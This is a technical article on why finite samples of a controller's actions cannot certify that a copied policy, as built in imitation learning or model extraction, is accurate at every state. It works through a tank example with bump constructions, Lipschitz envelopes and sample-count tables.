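# Why finite input-output samples of a policy cannot certify a uniform error bound over the whole state space

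## The claim to be judged, that a copied controller is accurate at every state

A controller is a device or program that measures the condition of a physical system and sets an action in response, as when an autopilot moves a rudder or a program in a chemical plant opens and closes a valve. To copy a controller, people record what it did in a number of situations, fit a function (often a neural network) to the records, and use that function in place of the original. This is usually called imitation learning when the controller's owner does it, and security researchers call it model extraction when an outsider does it without permission. The strongest claim about the copy's accuracy is that it stays within a fixed error of the original in every situation, including those nobody recorded. Because the records are finite and there are usually infinitely many situations, this claim needs an argument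 to support it.

### A controller on the unit square

The state s is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and S is the set of all states under consideration. A policy π, also called a controller, is a function that takes a state and returns an action. Unless stated otherwise, policies are deterministic (the same state always gives the same action) and memoryless (only the current state matters). The policy and the system form a closed loop in which the state determines the action, the action moves the system to a new state, and the new state determines the next action. In symbols, s(k+1) = f(s(k), π(s(k))), where k counts time steps and f, the dynamics, gives the next state from the current state and action.

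The example throughout is a tank described by its liquid level s₁ and its temperature s₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so the state space S is the unit square. The action is a single number between −2 and 2 that opens or closes a feed of hot liquid. The policy is π(s) = 2 − 2s₁ − 2s₂. It returns 2 when the tank is empty and cold, −2 when it is full and hot, and 0 at the centre of the square, where the tank comes to rest.

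An observer who does not know this formula collects samples, each of them one state together with the action the policy took there, and builds from them an estimate π̂, the copy. The claim to be judged is

max over s in S of ‖π̂(s) − π(s)‖ ≤ ψ.

The left side is the uniform error, the largest distance between the two actions over all states. When an action is a single number, ‖·‖ is the absolute value. The threshold ψ on the right is the largest error the claim allows. In the example, ψ = 0.04, which is one hundredth of the range of actions.

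### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose the observer has 100 samples on a regular grid, with each coordinate taking the values 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. The copy fits them perfectly. It equals the original everywhere except in a disc of radius 0.05 around the state (0.8, 0.3), where its error rises linearly from zero at the edge to 1.5 at the centre.

This copy has a uniform error of 1.5, more than 37 times what the claim allows, although it does very well on the usual measures. At the centre of the disc, the original returns −0.2 and closes the feed a little, while the copy returns 1.3 and opens it wide. The error on the samples is still zero, because the nearest ones lie just outside the disc, 0.07 from its centre. The disc covers 0.8% of the square, and the average error over the whole square is 0.0039, a tenth of the threshold. The R², the share of the variation in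 the original's actions that the copy reproduces, is 0.996.

Ordinary training produces milder versions of this. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 random samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, and its largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. The gap can appear even on the training data. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, fitted two small networks to a controller that balances a pendulum. For both networks, the largest error over the 350 training points was an outlier well above the median.

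### Who wants the claim

An attacker wants a copy that is accurate at every state so that they can predict what a plant will do next and plan around it. *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) sets the inequality above as its attacker's goal. Accuracy at the states the plant normally visits is enough for eavesdropping. But an attacker who then interferes will push the plant into states it does not normally visit, and the copy has to be accurate there too.

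Engineers also copy controllers for a more everyday reason, speed. Model predictive control, a widely used method, solves an optimisation problem at every time step to plan a sequence of future actions, applies the first, and then plans again. This can be too slow for the hardware. For a simulated chemical reactor, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replaced such a controller with a neural copy and cut the average computing time per action from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds. They first designed the original controller to tolerate any error in its action up to 0.05, a tenth of the range of actions, so that its safety guarantees would also hold for a copy within 0.05 of it at every state. The design therefore depends on the uniform bound, and if the copy's error exceeds 0.05 at a state the reactor reaches,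 the guarantees no longer apply.

The third interested party is the auditor, who has to check a system from outside. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a standing dispute in which auditors ask for more access to AI models and companies refuse, citing trade secrets and privacy. Auditors often get only black-box access, meaning inputs and outputs, but they can still learn a lot from it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra audited 32 models that predict the outcome of a stroke. These are risk models rather than controllers, but the copying problem is the same. GPT-6 Astra's copies reached a mean R² of 0.976, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

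That is a strong result about large flaws. The prompt listed the kinds of problem to look for. The one flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of its kind, and the subgroups with a planted error held 6% to 13% of the training patients. The disc in the tank example covers only 0.8% of the states, and an auditor needs more than a high R² to rule out a fault that small.

### From a uniform error to a prediction over time

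A bound on the error of single actions is useful because it carries over to whole runs. Start the real tank and a simulated one in the same state. The original policy drives the real tank and the copy drives the simulated one. Call their states s(k) and ŝ(k), and let e(k) be the distance between them, so that e(0) = 0. Two constants describe the system:

- a: if the original policy controls two tanks whose states are a distance r apart, then one step later they are at most a·r apart.
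- b: changing the action by an amount d changes the next state by at most b·d.

Now split one step in two. At the simulated state ŝ(k) the copy's action differs from the original's by at most ψ, which shifts the next state by at most b·ψ. Had the original policy acted at ŝ(k) as well, the two tanks would have ended up at most a·e(k) apart. Adding the two gives

e(k+1) ≤ a·e(k) + b·ψ.

The first half of the argument compares the copy with the original at ŝ(k), a state the real tank may never visit. The claim therefore has to cover every state the simulated run can reach, not just the states on the original's own path.

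With a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and ψ = 0.04, each step adds at most 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02:

- e(1) ≤ 0.8 × 0 + 0.02 = 0.02
- e(2) ≤ 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.036
- e(3) ≤ 0.8 × 0.036 + 0.02 = 0.0488
- e(4) ≤ 0.8 × 0.0488 + 0.02 ≈ 0.0590
- e(5) ≤ 0.8 × 0.0590 + 0.02 ≈ 0.0672

The bound keeps rising but never passes b·ψ/(1 − a) = 0.1. Comparing this system with two that tolerate error less well shows how much this result depends on a.

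| Step | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.149 |

The bound grows linearly when a = 1 and geometrically when a = 1.2. When a = 1.2, it exceeds the diagonal of the square from step 15 onward, which makes it useless.

An attacker cares about actions more than states. In the example, the policy's action changes by at most 2.83 per unit of distance, so the action predicted for step 5 can be off by 0.04 + 2.83 × 0.0672, or about 0.23, which is nearly six times ψ. An attacker who can read the true state at each step avoids the accumulated error and predicts the next action to within 0.04.

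Alsmeier and colleagues use the same sum to set safety margins, where *a* describes the plant under a fixed plan of actions. In a second example, a drone moving vertically, *a* is 1.05, *b* is 0.05 and the permitted error is 3 newtons of thrust. Over 29 steps the bound grows to 9.4, and the resulting margins take up 31% of the allowed altitude range and 37% of the allowed speed range. In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) prove stability with a recursion of the same form, but replace the distance with the cost of the best plan. Their theorem requires the error bound to hold at every state in the region, and they point out that a bound that fails at some states does not establish the result.

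An average bound still allows large errors at some states. If the simulated tank passes through the centre of the bad disc, the copy's error of 1.5 can throw it off by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 in one step, three quarters of the side of the square. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved a more general and more worrying result. They consider learners that see only an expert's own runs, do not know the dynamics, and return a smooth, memoryless copy. For some systems, the error on the expert's states can be made small, but every such learner has an error in use that is larger by a factor that grows like 1.05 to the power of the number of steps (about 130 after 100 steps), up to a ceiling. This happens even though the systems are stable, both on their own and under the expert. It does not contradict the recursion, which starts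 from a uniform bound that these learners do not have. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, call the mistakes on the demonstrations "on-expert error" and the gap between the runs "trajectory error".

### Watching and asking

How the observer gets the samples matters as much as how many there are. In passive observation, the observer sees only the states that the system happens to visit. With chosen queries, the observer picks states, possibly based on earlier answers, and asks the policy for its action at each one.

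A passive observer sees less of the state space when the controller is better. With a = 0.8, the tank's distance from its resting state shrinks by at least a fifth at every step. Even from a corner of the square, it is within 0.01 of the centre after 20 steps if nothing disturbs it. A day of observation could yield thousands of samples, nearly all of them close to the centre, while the bad disc lies 0.36 away.

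The same problem arises for attackers who learn a model of the plant rather than the controller. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues, 2026) notes that passive learning is hard to detect but can take long if the system spends much of its time in a steady state. Active learning, which injects signals to excite the system, is faster but easier to detect. In the paper's experiment, a simulated motor switches on and off at random, which produces many informative transitions. A real plant may produce fewer. *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2025) warns that a model learned this way can also go out of date when the plant's operation changes.

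Engineers can usually query the controller on any input they choose, because they own it. For the reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues evaluated the original controller at 6,417,883 states laid out to cover the region of interest. Liu and Yang's auditor could also choose its inputs, using a tool that returned only predictions. An attacker inside a control loop would have to feed the controller false measurements to choose its inputs. Query attacks on policies trained by reinforcement learning exist, but according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), work on them remains limited, partly because deployed policies tend to reveal only a discrete action without confidence scores.

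### Accurate, and certified accurate

The accuracy of a copy depends only on the copy π̂ and the original policy π, but certifying it also depends on what the observer knows. Certifying the claim means proving that the uniform error is at most ψ for every policy consistent with the samples and the stated assumptions, because the observer cannot tell which of these policies is the real one.

Proving that a copy's error has a maximum does not certify that the copy is accurate. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) contains a short argument that a largest copy error exists, because the original and the copy both return bounded actions. The argument is correct, but it does not show how large that error is. In the tank example, all actions lie between −2 and 2, so any copy that respects those limits has a uniform error of at most 4. This bound requires no samples, but it is a hundred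 times too large.

Testing measures a copy's error only at the states tested. Alsmeier and colleagues checked their copy of a reactor controller at 16,000 states along fresh simulated runs and found a largest error of 0.00086, far below the permitted 0.05. This is good evidence that the copy is accurate, but it is not proof for the remaining states. Their certificate relies on separate assumptions about how quickly the original and the copy can change between neighbouring states. Testing can, however, refute the claim, since a single state with an error above ψ is enough.

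A copy may be accurate even though nobody can prove it from the data. Suppose the function fitted to the 100 grid samples happens to equal the original controller, 2 − 2s₁ − 2s₂, so its uniform error is zero. The observer has only the samples, which would be the same if the original behaved differently somewhere between the grid points. A certificate would have to cover that case as well.

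## Checking whether the observations alone can support the claim

No finite set of samples from the tank is enough to certify a copy, no matter how the observer built it. Sajid and colleagues call the result "direct to show" and leave out the proof, which takes four steps.

### Two policies that fit the same samples

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the sampled states, π a policy that fits all the samples, π̂ any copy and ψ any threshold.

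1. Pick a state s* in S that is not among the samples. Because there are only finitely many samples, the nearest one lies at some distance r greater than zero.
2. Take a function β that equals H at s*, where H is larger than ψ, and equals zero at every state that is r or more away from s*. This is the bump.
3. Define two new policies, π₊ = π + β and π₋ = π − β. At every sampled state β is zero, so both return exactly the recorded action.
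4. At s* the two policies are 2H apart. The distance from π₊(s*) to the copy's action plus the distance from the copy's action to π₋(s*) is therefore at least 2H. Two numbers that add up to 2H or more cannot both be smaller than H, so the copy misses at least one of the two policies by H or more.

The claim is false for that policy, which fits every sample, so the observer cannot certify it. (If the action has several components, multiply β by a fixed direction.)

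In the tank example, take s* = (0.8, 0.3), which is 0.0707 from each of the four nearest samples. The original policy returns −0.2 there. With H = 0.05, the two new policies return −0.15 and −0.25. A copy within 0.04 of −0.15 has to return at least −0.19, and a copy within 0.04 of −0.25 has to return at most −0.21, so no copy can be within 0.04 of both. With H = 1.5, the two policies return 1.3 and −1.7, and they still agree on all 100 samples.

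Testing the copy on held-back samples does not help, because both policies fit those samples too.

Numerical analysts call such functions fooling functions. In *Approximation of Functions*, Krieg and Ullrich (2026) survey how well finitely many values determine a function, and they use fooling functions to find the smallest error any algorithm can guarantee. If two functions give the same data, every algorithm has an error of at least half the distance between them on at least one of the two.

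If actions have no limits, H can be arbitrarily large. The tank's actions lie between −2 and 2, which limits the error. Near s*, one policy can shift gradually from the original's action to 2, and another can shift to −2. Both stay within the limits and fit the samples, so any copy is wrong by at least 2 for one of them. A copy that returns the recorded action at the sampled states and 0 everywhere else is useless, but it is never wrong by more than 2. The smallest uniform error bound that the samples alone can certify is therefore 2, which is fifty times the threshold.

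### Smooth bumps and neural bumps

A natural reply is that real controllers are well behaved. The difficulty is that the usual ways of saying so still allow the bump. Let d be the distance from a state to (0.8, 0.3), and define

β(s) = 1.5 · exp(1 − 1/(1 − d²/0.07²)) if d < 0.07, and β(s) = 0 otherwise.

This bump is 1.5 high at its centre, 1.07 at a distance of 0.035 and 0.02 at 0.063. It flattens so quickly towards the edge that all its derivatives exist everywhere, including at the edge. The original policy plus or minus β is therefore infinitely differentiable, and it fits every sample.

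*Uniform recovery of high-dimensional $C^r$-functions* (2018) uses the same technique. Its proof shrinks a smooth bump and shifts it into the largest ball that contains no sample, whose size it finds by comparing volumes. For the tank, discs of radius 0.056 around 100 samples have a total area of 0.985, which is less than the area of the square. Some state is therefore at least 0.056 from every sample, wherever the observer places them. With a million samples, this distance is 0.00056. More samples make the bump narrower but don't limit its height.

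Steepness distinguishes a narrow, high bump from the original policy. The smooth bump above changes by up to 46 per unit of distance, compared with 2.83 for the original policy. A limit on steepness would exclude the bump, but smoothness alone doesn't imply such a limit.

"It is a neural network" fares no better. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which compute ρ(x) = max(0, x) from a weighted sum of their inputs. Take a simpler controller that reads only the liquid level t, with samples at 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. Three neurons make a bump between two of the samples:

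β(t) = 30·ρ(t − 0.75) − 60·ρ(t − 0.80) + 30·ρ(t − 0.85).

| Level t | First term | Second term | Third term | Bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.85 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 6 | −9 | 3 | 0 |

If the original controller is a ReLU network, adding three neurons produces another ReLU network that fits all ten samples but differs from the original by 1.5 at t = 0.80. The first neuron starts a rise, the second turns it into a fall of equal slope, and the third levels it off.

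With two inputs, three neurons in a single hidden layer cannot make a bump confined to a small disc. Berner and colleagues point out that this takes a further layer. The function that such a neuron computes has a crease along a whole straight line, and the crease does not stop at the edge of the disc. Their construction adds one tent-shaped function per input, subtracts a constant and passes the result through another ReLU. For the tank it becomes

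β(s) = 1.5 · ρ(20ρ(s₁ − 0.75) − 40ρ(s₁ − 0.80) + 20ρ(s₂ − 0.25) − 40ρ(s₂ − 0.30) − 1).

The bump uses five neurons, four in the first hidden layer and one in the second. At (0.8, 0.3), each pair contributes 1, the bracket equals 1, and the bump is 1.5 high. At all 100 samples, the bracket is zero or negative, so the bump is zero.

Knowing that the network has only one hidden layer does not let an observer certify the bound, because an error can avoid every sample without being a confined bump. Replacing t with s₁ in the three-neuron formula produces a ridge, 1.5 high, that crosses the whole square along the line s₁ = 0.80. The ridge misses every grid sample because each has an s₁ value of either 0.75 or less, or 0.85 or more.

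Larger networks have even more freedom, since a big enough ReLU network can reproduce any piecewise linear function exactly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to prove a related result about attribution scores, which rate how much each input contributes to a model's output. For common scoring methods, two models can have the same scores at an input and respond quite differently when that input changes. The theorem needs a rich class of models, and the paper notes that it does not apply to linear models. The argument about finite samples also needs a rich class. A bump half as wide needs inner weights twice as large, so a bound on the weights limits the errors that samples can miss, but knowing only that the policy is a neural network gives no useful limit.

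### Choosing the queries cleverly, or at random

So far, the samples have been a fixed list. An observer who can query the policy might hope to do better by using each answer to choose the next state to query, for example the state where two candidate copies of the policy disagree most.

Suppose the observer follows such a rule for n queries on the original policy π. After the run, we choose s* and a bump that avoids all n queried states. When the observer runs the same rule on π₊, the first query is the same because it doesn't depend on any answers. The bump is zero there, so the answer is the same too. The second query depends only on the first answer, so it is also the same, and so on through all n queries. The same argument applies to π₋. The observer therefore has identical records for all three policies and has to build the same copy for each.

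Querying s* would not have helped the observer, because we would then have put the bump at a state the observer had not queried. We can choose the bump after the rule is fixed because a certificate has to cover every policy that fits the observations.

Adaptive querying can still help when an assumption restricts the policy, but for some classes of functions the benefit is small. Krieg and Ullrich's survey reports a classical result for classes that are convex (any blend of two allowed functions is allowed) and symmetric (if f is allowed, so is −f). For these classes, adaptive queries can at best halve the guaranteed error, and they do not reduce the guaranteed uniform error at all.

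Monotone functions show why symmetry matters. If a function is increasing, its value between two samples lies between the two recorded values, so it cannot have a bump there. Adaptive queries also find where such a function crosses zero much faster. Ten evenly spaced queries locate the crossing on the unit interval to within 1/22, while ten rounds of halving the interval locate it to within 1/2048. The survey describes a method that approximates the whole function by repeating this search for many target values. For steep monotone functions, this method outperforms any fixed set of queries.

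Krieg, Novak and Ullrich (2026), in *On the power of adaption and randomization 2*, bound the gains from adaptive or randomised measurement. For any bounded convex class, symmetric or not, some fixed scheme with 2n − 1 measurements has a guaranteed error at most 27n times that of the best adaptive or randomised scheme with n. A measurement here can be a single value of the function or any continuous linear reading of it, such as an average over a region.

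Being able to query any point can also reduce the number of labels needed. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studies classifiers that divide space with a flat boundary. For some data distributions, the number of labels needed grows like 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error rate, if the learner can query only points it has sampled, but only like log(1/ε) if it can query any point. However, both learners are given in advance the fact that the boundary is flat, and the samples do not contain that information.

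Random queries require a separate argument, because nobody can place the bump to avoid them before they are drawn. They work well for finding a bump of known size. A disc of radius 0.05 covers 0.785% of the square, so 100 random queries miss it with a probability of 45%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that hitting a region of probability ε with a probability of at least 1 − η requires ln(1/η)/ε random tests. For this disc and 99% confidence, that is 587 queries.

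The observer does not know how wide the bump is. If its radius is 0.001, only about one in 540 such sets of 587 queries will include a point inside it. Once the queries are drawn, they form a finite list, so the four-step proof applies to them unchanged.

A stronger result covers the whole randomised procedure. Suppose the square is divided into 200 equal rectangles, each containing a bump of height 0.05 that points up or down according to a coin toss. An observer with 100 queries leaves at least 100 rectangles untouched and learns nothing about the coin tosses there. In each untouched rectangle, the copy can be within 0.04 of the policy at the top of the bump for at most one of the two outcomes. The probability that it is within 0.04 in all of them is therefore at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. This probability is an average over the coin tosses, so for at least one fixed pattern of bumps, the procedure's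 chance of success is no higher. Krieg and Ullrich explain this technique, which goes back to Bakhvalov and Yao, and use it to prove that random sampling gives no faster rate of improvement for functions of limited steepness.

The coin-toss argument doesn't conflict with the 587 queries that find the disc, because that number was calculated for a bump of fixed width. In the coin-toss argument, the bumps are chosen after the number of queries is fixed.

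Noisy observations do not make the bound easier to certify. Suppose the observer sees each action with a random error added. The two policies return the same action at every sampled state, so the noisy readings have the same distribution under both. An observer with exact readings could also add the same kind of noise to them, so exact data can establish anything that noisy data can.

### Watching the same plant for longer

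When an observer only watches the system, the policy helps determine which states come next. A policy with a bump might therefore eventually steer the plant differently, which would reveal the bump.

Running the two policies does not reveal the bump if it lies off the path. If two identical tanks start in the same state, one under π and one under π₊, both policies return the same action because the bump is zero there. Both tanks then move to the same next state, where the bump is zero again. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the two runs never differ.

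The tank settles quickly and is within 0.29 of the centre after four steps, even from a corner. The smooth bump around (0.8, 0.3) begins just beyond that distance, so in a run of a thousand steps it can affect at most the first four actions. If it affects none of those, the run does not reveal it. Even an endless run can miss a bump, because its states converge to the centre. Any state other than the centre that the run does not visit is therefore at least some fixed distance from every state it does visit, which leaves room for a bump.

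New starting states add information, as do disturbances that push the tank off its usual path. A month of operation with frequent upsets can be more informative than ten quiet years. But it still yields finitely many samples, and the difference between the two policies may not appear until an attacker pushes the tank into the unsampled part of the square.

### Where the data do settle the question

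Step 1 of the proof requires a state that the observer has not sampled. If S is finite and the observer has sampled every state in it, no such state exists, and the samples fully determine the policy.

Querying every state can be practical for a digital controller. A 12-bit sensor has 2¹² = 4,096 possible readings, so a memoryless controller with two of them has 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible states. At a thousand queries per second, querying them all takes under five hours. At 20.73 milliseconds per action, the average time of the reactor controller that Alsmeier and colleagues copied, it takes about four days, which is feasible for the controller's owner.

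With six such sensors, the number of states is 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹. Testing them all at a billion queries per second would take roughly 150,000 years. Memory also increases the number of inputs. If the controller with two sensors also uses the previous pair of readings, it has 2⁴⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a thousand queries per second would take almost 9,000 years.

The list has to be complete. If it includes 16,777,215 of the 16,777,216 states, the action at the missing state can still be anything within the limits. *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* (2026) proves a version of this for a model that makes probabilistic predictions in finitely many contexts. In each context, an independent hidden sign tilts the prediction one way or the other. After any number of queries, even adaptive or randomised ones, the sign in each unqueried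 context is still equally likely to be plus or minus.

The other exception is an infinite sample. If the policy is continuous and the observer knows its action at every state with rational coordinates, then its action is determined everywhere. The sampled states are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to any state s in the square. As sampled states approach s, continuity requires their actions to approach the action at s.

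The smallest error bound that anyone can certify for the tank is 2 after ten samples and still 2 after a billion. It drops to zero only when the infinite list is complete, and no observer ever completes it. The copy's actual error may be much smaller than the certified bound. If the observer keeps adding samples from a dense list and always copies the action of the nearest one, the uniform error for any continuous policy on the square eventually falls below 0.04 and stays there, but the observer can never tell from the samples when that has happened.

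### Are the bump policies contrived?

Probably nobody would build a tank controller with a spike 0.14 wide in the middle of its range, which is a good reason to expect the copy to be accurate.

It is also an assumption about the policy, and the samples do not support it. Suppose an observer thinks, before seeing any data, that the plain policy π is a thousand times as likely as the bumped policy π₊. Both policies fit every sample equally well, so the odds stay at a thousand to one whether there are 100 samples or 100 million. Samples can rule out bumps at the sampled states, but they do not change the observer's opinion about the states between them.

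That opinion can be wrong for ordinary reasons. An engineer might add a rule that closes the tank's feed whenever the level reads below 0.04, because such a reading suggests a leak or a failed sensor. At (0.02, 0.5) the original formula returns 0.96, while the rule returns −2. The affected strip covers 4% of the square but contains no samples, since the lowest is at 0.05. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, although some buyers will drive in snow on nearly every trip. Berner and colleagues found that trained networks can have spikes between the samples even when nobody put them there.

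Krieg and Ullrich treat assumptions of this kind as part of the problem statement. Prior knowledge about the function defines a class of possible functions, and the worst error over that class is the best bound that this knowledge can guarantee. They concede that the right class is hard to identify in many applications. Someone who calls bumps unlikely has therefore only partly described a class, and still has to define it precisely enough to calculate with.

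For the tank, one candidate assumption is that more liquid or more heat never makes the controller open the feed further. The controller's purpose could justify this assumption. It rules out the bump at (0.8, 0.3), since the action there must now lie between the recorded 0 at (0.75, 0.25) and the recorded −0.4 at (0.85, 0.35). A copy that returns −0.2 is therefore within 0.2 of the original at that state, and the same holds at the midpoints of all the other grid squares. This certifies a bound at those points, but the bound is five times too weak for ψ = 0.04 and does not cover the strip between the outermost samples and the edge of the state space. The leak rule would also break the assumption, because under that rule a rise in level from 0.03 to 0.05 opens the feed, but it would leave all 100 samples unchanged.

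## Adding smoothness and coverage, and counting the samples

A limit on how steep the policy can be also limits how high a bump can rise between neighbouring samples. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L, moving the state by a distance r changes the action by at most L·r. The tank's policy satisfies this with L = 2.83, but suppose the observer knows only that L = 10 is large enough. Establishing even that is a hard problem.

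The observer also has to know how well the samples cover the state space. The fill distance h measures this as the largest distance from any state in S to the nearest sampled state. For the 100 grid samples, h is 0.0707. The centre of each grid square is this far from the samples at its corners, and each corner of the state space is this far from the nearest sample.

### A bound for every state

Take any state s and let x be the nearest sample, at most h away. Let L̂ be the copy's own Lipschitz constant.

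1. Between s and x, the copy's action changes by at most L̂·h.
2. At x, the copy and the original differ by at most the largest error at the samples.
3. Between x and s, the original's action changes by at most L·h.

Adding these up gives

uniform error ≤ largest error at the samples + (L + L̂)·h.

Suppose the copy is 2 − 2s₁ − 2s₂, which matches the policy exactly. Its error at the samples is zero and L̂ is 2.83, so the bound is (10 + 2.83) × 0.0707 = 0.907. That is less than half the bound of 2 from the samples alone, but nearly 23 times the threshold.

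The bound is tight here. At the corner (0, 0), the copy returns 2. The nearest sample, at (0.05, 0.05), has an action of 1.8. A policy with L = 10 could fit all 100 samples and still fall to 1.093 at the corner, which differs from the copy by 0.907.

A cruder copy that always returns the action of the nearest sample has a better guarantee. Its action at s is the same as at x, so step 1 contributes nothing and the error is at most L·h = 0.707. *SurCo* (Ferber, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on learning to solve optimisation problems, proves this for any function with a known L. It also describes a case in which no finite L exists, where a connected set of inputs leads to outputs in separate pieces, as when a valve can only be open or shut. The tank's leak rule has no finite L either, because it makes the action jump at a level of 0.04. Assuming L = 10 rules out the leak rule, so if an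 engineer has added it, the certificate is wrong.

### The highest and lowest policies that fit

Each sample limits the policy everywhere, not just nearby. If the policy returned the action aᵢ at xᵢ, then its action at s lies within L·‖s − xᵢ‖ of aᵢ. Applying all the samples at once gives an upper and a lower envelope:

u(s) = the smallest value of aᵢ + L·‖s − xᵢ‖ over all samples,

l(s) = the largest value of aᵢ − L·‖s − xᵢ‖ over all samples.

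Both envelopes fit the samples and obey the limit L, so either could be the real policy. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) studies the copy halfway between them. Its worst-case error at s is half the gap, the smallest possible for any action chosen there. If the recorded actions contain noise of a known maximum size, each envelope moves outward by that amount.

At the state (0.8, 0.3), the four nearest samples are 0.0707 away and have actions 0, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. The lowest action gives the upper envelope, −0.4 + 0.707 = 0.307, and the highest gives the lower envelope, 0 − 0.707 = −0.707. These envelopes rule out the bumped policies that returned 1.3 and −1.7 there. The halfway copy returns the midpoint, −0.2, so its error there is at most 0.507.

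The corners are worse. At (1, 0), where the tank is full and cold, only one sample is close. Its action is 0, so the envelopes are at −0.707 and 0.707. The best bound anyone can certify for the whole square is therefore 0.707, almost 18 times ψ.

That figure equals L·h, and no method can guarantee less. To see why, suppose every recorded action is 0. The upper envelope is then L times the distance to the nearest sample, and the lower envelope is its negative. At the state farthest from all samples, they are 2·L·h apart, provided the action limits allow it. Any copy, however it was built, must differ from at least one of them by at least L·h there. The nearest-sample copy's error never exceeds L·h.

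The tank's policy already changes by up to 2.83 per unit of distance, so a bump can add a slope of only 10 − 2.83 = 7.17 before the total might exceed the limit of 10. An error of at least 7.17·h is therefore still possible wherever the samples are.

### Counting the samples

To certify ψ = 0.04 with L = 10 whatever the data, the observer needs h ≤ 0.04/10 = 0.004.

A data set of 150 samples falls far short of this. Comparing areas as for 100 samples shows that some state is at least 1/√(150π) = 0.046 from every sample, wherever the observer places them. With flat data, the error could therefore reach 10 × 0.046 = 0.46, over ten times ψ. For the tank's sloping policy, it could reach at least 7.17 × 0.046 = 0.33.

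A regular grid divides each side of the state space into m equal parts and has a sample at the centre of each small cube. The states farthest from a sample are the corners of the cubes, half a diagonal away. With d state variables, this distance is √d/(2m). It must be at most 0.004, so m must be at least 125√d. The grid has m^d samples.

| State variables | Samples per side | Samples in the grid | Minimum for any arrangement | Time for the grid at 1,000 queries per second |
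|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 177 | 31,329 | 19,900 | 31 seconds |
| 3 | 217 | 10.2 million | 3.7 million | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | 307 | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 27,000 years |
| 12 | 434 | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 4.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²¹ years |

The minimum comes from the same comparison of volumes used for the 150 samples. Ferber and colleagues state that the number of samples is at least (L/ψ)^d times the volume of the state space, divided by the volume of a ball of radius 1. In twelve dimensions, a better arrangement than the grid could reduce the number of samples by a factor of a thousand, but this would make no practical difference. Twelve-dimensional state spaces are common. For example, the state of a drone that behaves as a rigid body has three numbers each for position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation.

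The sample count also rises with a more cautious choice of L. An observer who assumes L = 20 needs about four times as many samples in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve.

### Why a working controller covers its states badly

All of these counts assume that the observer can choose where to sample, which a passive observer cannot do. Even disturbances at every step do not guarantee that the samples cover the square. Suppose the tank starts at rest and a disturbance pushes it by up to 0.02 at every step. The controller shrinks the distance from the centre by at least a fifth before each push, so this distance never exceeds 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.1. Every corner of the square is therefore at least 0.707 − 0.1 = 0.607 from every sample the observer collects.

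The fill distance therefore stops shrinking at 0.607, and L·h stays above 6. The limits on the action already give a tighter bound of 2, so after a year of watching, the best certified error for the whole square is still 2, the same as with no samples.

Engineers design controllers to behave this way. In *Explicit feedback synthesis for nonlinear robust model predictive control driven by quasi-interpolation*, Ganguly and Chatterjee (2023) set out to prove a property of this kind for their copied controllers. The property limits the distance from rest by a term that fades with time, a term that depends on the largest disturbance so far, and a constant.

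The data can cover the small region very well. A disc of radius 0.1 needs only about 1,000 well-placed samples to reach h = 0.004, and a plant that runs for long enough under varied disturbances may supply them. Those samples would be enough for an eavesdropper, but not for an attacker who pushes the tank's state out of the disc.

### Assumptions that lower the count

A limit on how fast the slope changes can reduce the number of samples needed far more than a limit on the slope. Suppose the slope along each coordinate direction changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the copy interpolates linearly between grid samples along each coordinate. With a grid step of Δ, the error is at most d·K·Δ²/8. For K = 10 and ψ = 0.04, the tank needs a step of at most 0.126, which takes 9 samples per side, or 81 instead of 31,329. The count is 11 million in six dimensions and 7 × 10¹⁵ in twelve. With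 limits on higher derivatives, the error can fall with a higher power of Δ, which reduces the counts further, but d always stays in the exponent.

Many controllers are not this smooth. A controller that hits a limit on its action has a crease there, where its slope changes abruptly. Creases are normal in predictive control. Ganguly and Chatterjee note that for linear systems with quadratic costs and flat-sided constraints, the optimal policy consists of flat pieces joined together. Such a policy has a finite L but no finite K.

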